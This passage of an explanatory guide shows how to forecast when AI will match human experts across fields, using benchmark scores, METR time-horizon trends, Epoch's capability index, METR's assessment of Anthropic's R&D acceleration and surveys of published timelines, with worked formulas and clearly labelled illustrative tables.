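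The scoring rules differ as well. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which reran APEX-Agents in its own harness with a judge adapted from the original, counted a task as passed only if the answer met every criterion. An answer with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even though it would meet nine of them on average. The rubrics also include no human score for comparison, so 30% on APEX-Agents does not mean that the AI equals a banker or lawyer on 30% of tasks. Mercor, the company behind the test, used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how far that took them from ordinary office work.

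Some of the low scores came from poor harnesses. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham also suspect that APEX-Agents lowered models' scores by giving them 79 unfamiliar tools. By July 2026, agents on the Remote Labor Index had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts before submission. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better harnesses. Better models probably account for much of it. An earlier harness upgrade brought Opus 4.5 to only 4%, and in July Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 (8.3%) in the same harness. However, Fable 5 had a spending cap of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, because its tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) cost more.

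### What an average hides

A hypothetical system has the following win-plus-tie rates in ten fields. The bar for expert level is 60%, which is close to parity with experts if graders call a fifth of the comparisons ties.

| Field | Win-plus-tie rate |
|---|---|
| Software | 94% |
| Market research | 92% |
| Bookkeeping | 90% |
| Customer correspondence | 88% |
| Contract review | 86% |
| Financial modelling | 84% |
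| Video editing | 46% |
| Architectural drawing | 44% |
| Music production | 40% |
| Lesson planning | 36% |

The rates add up to 700, so the mean is 70%. The minimum is 36%. Six fields are above the bar, so breadth is 60%. A second system that scores exactly 70% in every field has the same mean, but its minimum is 70% and its breadth is 100%. But if a customer needs a rate of 90%, the first system is good enough in three fields and the second in none. A forecaster who reports breadth should therefore also state the bar and the minimum.

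In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on the firm's overall index, six points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on the firm's adaptation of GDPval. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a contest. With a 45-point lead, Sol should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−45/400)) ≈ 56% of comparisons. Astra may have scored lower partly because it took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45.

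The ECI, Epoch AI's single score per model, can hide differences in the same way. Epoch's breakdown by field puts Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. The six-point gap between the two fields is a real difference, since only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. But Epoch scales each field's scores to the general level, so the scores compare Astra with other models, not with mathematicians or programmers. Astra could be further above human professionals in software than in mathematics and still get these scores. The breakdown also doesn't cover law or design.

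Results for a single field are reliable only if they cover enough tasks, and GDPval's public set has five per occupation. Suppose each task produces one verdict and a system has a 50% chance of winning it. In any given occupation, the system has a 6 ÷ 32 ≈ 19% chance of winning at least four of the five tasks, so on average it will do so in about eight of the 44 occupations by luck alone. With the full set's 30 tasks per occupation, the chance of winning at least 80% drops below 0.1%. A developer who lists the occupations in which its model "excels" on the public set may therefore be listing results that are due to luck.

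### Checks on a claim of breadth

A forecaster should first find out who ran the test. To its credit, OpenAI ranked a competitor first when it launched GDPval, but a developer still chooses the settings and decides what to publish. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points just by telling it to check its work and formatting more carefully. At Astra's launch, OpenAI described the model as state of the art in professional work, but Artificial Analysis found a decline on tasks from OpenAI's own benchmark. Artificial Analysis used an unofficial version of the benchmark, so its result doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but the result is reason enough to wait for a second test before accepting the claim.

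The next check is whether the tasks were public before the model's training ended. Mercor published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with rubrics and model answers, so a high score from a model trained later is weak evidence. OpenAI released the prompts and files for 220 GDPval tasks, the same ones that produced the launch results. The Remote Labor Index is much safer because 230 of its 240 projects are private. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private, but their published scores come from the public part, where scores will become less reliable as developers train new models. Web access can also leak answers. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks are set before events that have since happened, such as an advance analysis of the energy market in early 2025, so a model can now look up what happened.

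The results also depend on who graded the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an AI judge can help show which of two systems is better, but not whether either is at expert level.

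Human graders need checking as well. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. But nearly every project failed, so agreement that high could arise by chance. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree on 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94% of them. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the evaluators would agree on work close to professional standard. The evaluators also took only 11 minutes on average. On GDPval, a second group of experts looked at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and preferred its work in about 23% of their ratings.

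The last check is which fields the benchmarks leave out. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, proprietary software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and anything that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. Sun and colleagues used a language model to help map earlier benchmarks onto their 55 fields, and found that GDPval covers 16 of them and the Remote Labor Index 14. Together, 16 major benchmarks left 13 fields uncovered.

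When some fields are untested, breadth can only be estimated as a range. Suppose a system is above the bar in 12 of the 16 fields that GDPval covers, and nobody has tested it in the other 39. Its breadth is at least 12 ÷ 55 ≈ 22%, if it fails in all the untested fields, and at most (12 + 39) ÷ 55 ≈ 93%, if it passes in all of them. Narrowing that range requires more tests or an argument that results in some fields predict results in others.

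### How far one field predicts another

One general ability may explain most of the differences between AI models. If so, a model's strong result in law is good evidence that it will also do well in an untested field such as logistics, because both depend on the same ability.

The ECI is built on this idea. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve for each benchmark that turns a model's ECI into an expected score. In its simplest form,

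expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI, D is the difficulty of the benchmark on the same scale and a is the steepness of the curve. With a = 0.1, a model at 160 should score 82% on a benchmark of difficulty 145 and 8% on one of difficulty 185. So GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index are compatible with a single general ability, because one test may simply be harder. *Agents' Last Exam* also offers some support. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 have similar profiles there, with average scores of roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education.

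Differences in how models rank from one test to another are harder to explain by a single ability. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were almost level on *Agents' Last Exam*, at 24.0% and 22.0%, each in its own developer's harness. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 38 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, a gap too large to be luck. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) documents a similar lasting pattern, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field.

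*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single score with four, and adds nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as if they had taken the same tests. It finds that AI models have probably passed the average person, but not human experts, on one of the four abilities, fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems). The extra detail makes the results less stable. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates when AI would overtake the top human groups by months to years.

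Part of the apparent general ability may also come from comparing old models with new ones. Developers have added computing power and training data every year, which has improved most skills at once, so even otherwise unrelated skills would rise together in such a comparison. A fairer test is whether, among models released at about the same time, the best in one field are also the best in another. The contrast between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggests that this is only weakly true when the work shifts from text and code to images and 3D models.

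We can quantify the disagreement using the system that passed in 12 of 16 tested fields. Someone who believes in one general ability and considers the tested fields typical would expect the same 75% pass rate in the other 39 fields, giving a breadth of 75%. A sceptic might divide the untested fields into 25 that mainly produce text or code, each with a 70% chance of passing, and 14 that depend on visual work or specialist software, each with a 20% chance. That gives a breadth of (12 + 17.5 + 2.8) ÷ 55 ≈ 59%. The sceptic's figure seems the better starting point because GDPval's fields lean heavily towards research and writing.

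## Projecting measured trends to a date

Any measurement of breadth goes out of date within months because the systems keep improving. Forecasting when an ability will arrive requires a measure that rises fairly regularly, an estimate of how fast it rises, and a level that counts as arrival. The most widely used such measure is the time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it on the reasoning that AI agents more often struggle to string many actions together than lack the skill for a single step.

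### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months to target = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the current one. Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the target is a working month of 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). The target is 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings. That takes about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 23 months if it doubles every 6.8 months.

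The months run from the date of the model's test, not the date of the forecast. The 16 hours in this example is METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, so the two target dates are March 2027 and February 2028. That estimate is a minimum, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. By the same formula, the best horizon in December 2026, nine months after the test, should be about 90 hours on the fast trend and 40 on the slow one, so a good new measurement could show which trend is holding before either target date.

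A model with a 167-hour horizon at 50% success still fails half of month-long tasks, and its horizon at 80% success is much shorter. Forecasters therefore have to justify their choice of target. Someone who thinks that expert work in a field rarely involves more than a week of uninterrupted effort could set the target at 40 hours, which removes two doublings and makes the projected date 7 to 14 months earlier.

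### The choice of fitting window

A doubling time depends on which models the analyst includes in the fit. The measurements METR (2026) revised in January give a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The table shows how many months it takes to reach 167 hours at each rate from three starting points.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 16 hours | From 32 hours |
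|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 24 | 22 | 15 |

Changing the window moves the projected date by 8 to 13 months. Changing the starting horizon from 12 to 32 hours moves it by 4 to 9 months. Doubling the starting horizon brings the date forward by only one doubling time, whereas a slower rate lengthens every remaining doubling.

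This holds only if the starting point is known to within a factor of two or three. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 11 months even at the fastest of the three rates. For a model at the limit of the test, the starting point therefore matters about as much as the window.

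A forecast made in January 2026 shows how much a projection can depend on the period used to fit the trend. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Projecting from five hours with the 89-day doubling time instead would have given about 86 hours by the end of the year, more than three times her median.

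The most recent window is not always best, because short windows contain few models and one unusual release can change the slope. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) might already have brought models to eight hours by then. It had not, so forecasters have recently erred in both directions.

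The number of doublings left to the target seems a better guide to which growth rate to use. A doubling every 89 days for two years makes about eight doublings, so a forecast that needs 3.4 more requires the fast trend to continue for less than half as long as it has already lasted. A forecast that needs 15 more requires it to continue for nearly twice as long as it has lasted, and should give considerable weight to the slower rates.

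### METR's update of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. In January it had expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but Opus 4.6 still solved some of the hardest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes, because only the failures put an upper limit on the estimate of its ability. Without that limit, he writes, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

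On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published the update with the much longer tasks. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that some abilities continue to improve exponentially. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months. The example above uses a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is between the January rates for models since 2024 and since 2023.

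Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but it is harder to establish how long they take people. Cotra points out that the human times for METR's longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements, because it is expensive to pay skilled people to spend weeks on a test. If the guesses are twice the true times, the measured horizon is also twice as long as it should be, and the forecast date is one doubling time too early. Overestimating by the same factor at every task length doesn't change the slope of the trend, but if the factor grows with task length, progress also looks faster than it is.

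METR also tested work that can't be checked automatically. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Yet Opus 5.5, released in September, scored "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The two results are compatible if a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

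METR (2026) had already included both kinds of work in September, when it spent ten business days testing Opus 5.5 before release. One of its five tasks was a restricted version of a contest that ranks entries by how quickly they train a small language model. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality.

A forecaster can't put the results on evaluation design into the formula. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are two grades, a year apart, on a scale without units, so a forecaster can't use them to work out how long the next grade will take. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks that are hard to check will remain difficult to establish. The evidence on this kind of work supports the claim that AI is improving, but not an estimate of the doubling time.

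### Why software trends may not carry over

Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. In programming and mathematics, a computer can supply one in seconds by running the code or checking the proof, so a developer can have a model practise on millions of problems. The value of a research direction, a school curriculum or a company's strategy may become clear only years later, so a model can't practise choosing them in the same way. If fast progress in software comes largely from such practice, the same model will improve more slowly in fields without quick feedback.

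Measurements of acceleration fit this explanation. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in several measures of ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on another benchmark, which tests unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not be general.

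Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further and argues that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require the careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. These differences are good reasons not to apply a horizon measured on software tasks to management or nursing, but they are weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, because much paid work also has clear instructions and a result that someone can check.

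A separate horizon for each field would help most. METR made a first attempt in July 2025, using existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in several domains. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate, while self-driving cars were improving much more slowly. The estimates are old, and the benchmarks varied in how well they recorded human times, but the pattern is still useful for separating two kinds of lag. If a field's horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than software's and grows at the same rate, the field is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, it reaches any given horizon 21 to 27 months later than software. A field whose horizon grows more slowly falls further behind every year.

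### The trend in the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test than the time horizon does. It also rises by a roughly constant number of points each year, so the projection needs only a division:

months to target = 12 × (target score − present score) ÷ points gained per year

Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These rates suggest that progress among the leading models as a group has sped up by only about 17%, though the comparison mixes two versions of the index and two periods.

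No index score marks expert level, so the target has to come from a benchmark. On Epoch AI's logistic curves, a model should score 50% when its index score equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, with an index score of 166, should score about 13% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 185 and a steepness of 0.1. To reach 50%, a model would need another 19 points, which would take about 16 months at 14 points a year or 14 months at 16.4 points a year. If human professionals have taken the same benchmark, the forecaster can use their score as the target instead of 50%.

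A forecast like this assumes that the benchmark behaves like the others in the index. Those are mostly tests that a computer can score, so the index, like the time horizon, is less informative about fields that depend on judgement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that recent progress is faster than a long-run fit implies comes from METR's review of a single company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic had invited the review and had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any such removal.

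METR's main finding is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR calls the figure very uncertain and considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7, in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, did not include them.

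METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI help accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists people and does not yet make the important contributions by itself.

Anthropic has also been spending more, hiring more and buying more data, which could explain much of the gain. METR's answer is strongest on training compute. Anthropic uses far more of it than before, but its use has not been growing any faster, and steady growth in an input can't by itself explain why progress sped up. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez summarises the rest of METR's case in a review of the assessment. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they can explain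 why it has lasted. The speed-up also began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which is consistent with Claude having contributed to it.

AI help and spending are harder to separate than this dispute implies, because AI help uses computing power, which costs money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* calculates that its median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. If Anthropic's researchers work similarly, part of what METR counts as AI help is also a fast-growing expense. A forecaster who expects the speed-up to continue therefore has to assume that the spending will continue too.

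Outsiders can't check the 80% properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives this estimate very little weight, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

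The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Claude Mythos came out of a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a single jump in ability. If the fit allows for such a jump, Rodriguez reports, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That is true, but it means readers have to trust evidence they can't see. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, so some of it may have been catching up. METR adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its baseline unrepresentative.

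Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. A claim that progress is twice as fast needs such a scale, and this problem would remain even with full access. Stretching or squeezing the upper part of the Epoch index would make the acceleration grow or disappear without changing the order of any two models. The objection has less force when the index is used only to predict benchmark scores, because the predictions can be checked against the actual scores whatever the units mean.

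In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two, the threshold at which its safety policy requires stronger precautions. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic first stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and later, according to Rodriguez, that it had crossed it.

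### What a speed-up does to the date

If each point on the index always corresponds to the same number of doublings in the time horizon, a forecaster can divide the old doubling time by the speed-up. At the old rate of 6.8 months per doubling, the time horizon takes 23 months to grow from 16 to 167 hours. It would take 18 months with a speed-up of 1.3, 16 months with Ord's 1.4, 12 months with 1.9 and 8 months with 3.

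A factor of 1.9 gives the same 12 months as the 3.6-month doubling time, because 6.8 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 3.6. A doubling time fitted to recent models already includes any acceleration that has taken place, so halving the 3.6 months because of METR's assessment counts the same speed-up twice.

METR found no clear shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would hold back further acceleration at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment and had seen only the public version.

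A steady change in doubling time matters more the further away the target is. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 3.4 doublings needed to reach a horizon of one working month take about 11 months, compared with 12 at a constant doubling time. But any number of doublings would take less than 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite within three years. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches a working month after about 14 months and never becomes infinite. An infinite horizon is possible because any system that could complete at least half of all tasks of every length would have one. Forecasters who agree about 2027 can therefore disagree completely about 2030 because they make different assumptions about how the doubling time changes, which current data can barely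 test.

The faster rate seems reasonable for checkable work in software and mathematics over the next year or two, with Ord's 1.4 as a cautious alternative. There is no good reason yet to apply the speed-up to fields where nobody has measured one.

### A date for each field

Forecasting when AI will match experts across many fields requires an arrival date for each field, which the formula can calculate separately. The horizons and doubling times in the table below are invented to illustrate the method. Every field has a target of 167 hours, and the projections start from 1 December 2026.

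| Field | Present horizon | Doubling time | Months to target | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 hours | 4 months | 8 | August 2027 |
| Financial analysis | 8 hours | 5 months | 22 | September 2028 |
| Contract drafting | 4 hours | 6 months | 32 | August 2029 |
| Architectural drawing | 30 minutes | 6 months | 50 | February 2031 |
| Staff training | 1 hour | 12 months | 89 | April 2034 |

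AI is projected to match experts in software two years before the middle field, and in staff training more than four and a half years after it. Architectural drawing is late because its horizon starts short. Staff training starts with a longer horizon, but it grows half as fast because it takes months to find out whether people have learned. Results can also vary widely within a single field. In AI research at OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% in writing code to run finished models.

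Few fields have enough data for this treatment, so a forecaster who wants to cover 50 or 100 of them usually has to assume a spread. The simplest choice is a normal distribution of arrival dates. The breadth at time t is then

breadth(t) = Φ((t − μ) / σ)

where μ is the date by which half the fields have arrived, σ is the standard deviation of the arrival dates in years, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The next table again uses illustrative numbers. Both columns put μ at the beginning of 2028, one with a standard deviation of two years and the other with four.

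| On 1 January | Breadth, σ = 2 years | Breadth, σ = 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 31% | 40% |
| 2028 | 50% | 50% |
| 2029 | 69% | 60% |
| 2030 | 84% | 69% |
| 2031 | 93% | 77% |
| 2032 | 98% | 84% |
| 2033 | 99% | 89% |

With the two-year spread, AI reaches half the fields at the start of 2028, 90% of them by mid-2030 and 99% by late August 2032. It reaches "nearly every field" more than four years after "most fields", even though the technology doesn't slow down in between. So two forecasters may have the same expectations even if one predicts expert-level AI "across many fields" in 2028 and the other predicts it in "all" fields in 2032. With the four-year spread, AI doesn't reach 90% of fields until early 2033.

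The curve also implies a value for the present, which the forecaster can test. With the two-year spread, AI should have reached about 30% of fields by 1 December 2026. If careful testing puts today's breadth at 15%, the curve is wrong, and a forecaster who keeps the same spread would have to move the midpoint a year later, to the start of 2029. If tests cover only some of the fields, they leave a range of possible values for today's breadth, and each value implies a different midpoint.

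The bell curve probably gives dates that are too early for the slowest fields. It is symmetrical, but the arrival dates in the invented table stretch much further after the middle date than before it, because fields without quick feedback may combine short horizons with slow growth. A curve with a longer tail on the late side would leave the date for half the fields unchanged and push back the date for 99% of them.

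The standard deviation in this formula measures how much fields differ from one another, not how unsure the forecaster is, and confusing the two produces badly overconfident forecasts. On the two-year curve, breadth reaches 90% in mid-2030. Suppose the midpoint is uncertain, equally likely to fall before or after the start of 2028, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Breadth then reaches 90% by mid-2030 only if the midpoint falls by the start of 2028, so the chance is 50%, not 90%. The expected breadth in mid-2030 is also lower, at about 85%, because the two sources of variation combine into a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 years.

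## Using and correcting other people's forecasts

Projecting a trend takes one measure and one assumption about its growth. Other forecasters may know things the measure leaves out, such as how research is going inside an AI company or why a profession resists automation. But their published dates for something like expert-level AI range from 2027 to 2098, and the forecasters are rarely answering the same question.

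### Where the dates come from

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a response rate of 10% and a usable sample of 1,580. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group pays respondents and keeps its invitation vague so that it doesn't hear only from people with strong views. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls, according to Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The sample probably underrepresents people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The answers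 are also old, because AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and didn't publish them until September 2026.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It launched with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters answer the same questions. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament. For many questions, panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and explain their reasoning. Because the same people return, the institute can tell when they have changed their minds.

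Metaculus gives more weight to recent predictions when it combines them, so its forecast dates can change within days of news. However, anyone can forecast there, regardless of expertise.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, builds explicit models. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of its model uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers:

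months to target = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That gives 5 × log2(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. A present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR had measured in a study, would add a year. The full model also simulates computing power and the effect of AI on research. The forecasters then adjust its output by judgement (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Eli Lifland, for example, moved his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model.

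| Source and date of answers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | When is there a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | When is there a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated? | 2098 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | If most panelists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, in what year will that happen? | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
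| Metaculus, July 2026 | When will "weakly general" AI arrive? | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | When will the first general AI system arrive? | October 2032 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | When will a superhuman AI researcher arrive, if nobody deliberately slows down? | Likely 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Will AI that can automate all white-collar work arrive before 2028? | 35–65% chance |

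The AI Futures dates are the newest and the least settled. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI so good that a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the group about AI progress, gave a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. Three months later, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) agreed on 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

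They also ran several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Many of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. METR's estimate also depends heavily on assumptions about the difficulty of test questions. When METR changed those assumptions, the growth in Anthropic's scores came out at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

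### How much of the gap comes from the wording

The AI Futures date of 2027 is 23 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date of 2050. Comparing the same people's answers to different questions helps to separate the effects of question wording from disagreement between forecasters.

The most extreme case is AI Impacts, whose two questions produced dates 56 years apart, more than twice the gap between AI Futures and LEAP. The group assigns questions at random, so differences between respondents can't explain the 56-year gap. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, every occupation should be automatable at about the same time. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers do not know why the difference is so large.

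LEAP's experts also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but they don't expect AGI until 20 years after that. Metaculus forecasters put only four years between "weakly general" and "general" AI. AI Futures thinks the step from a superhuman researcher to AI that can automate all white-collar work may take less than a year.

White-collar automation is also the closest match to LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. If the AI Futures forecasters answered LEAP's question, their date would probably move from 2027 to about 2028, leaving 22 years of real disagreement. LEAP's experts would presumably date a superhuman AI researcher between 2030 and 2050, because it is harder to build than a system that handles eight-hour software tasks. The difference in wording therefore explains about one year of the gap on the AI Futures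 view, but could explain up to 20 on LEAP's. The two groups disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures forecasters expect such a system to improve AI so quickly that other office work is soon automated too, which is hard to reconcile with LEAP's dates.

Some differences in wording are small and easy to correct. LEAP's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that condition, experts give a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057. The forecast is also for when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after someone builds it. The AI Futures dates are too early as predictions of what will happen, because they assume no deliberate slowdown.

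People also confuse the most likely year with the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. One group's forecast can also produce headlines with very different dates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the basis of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

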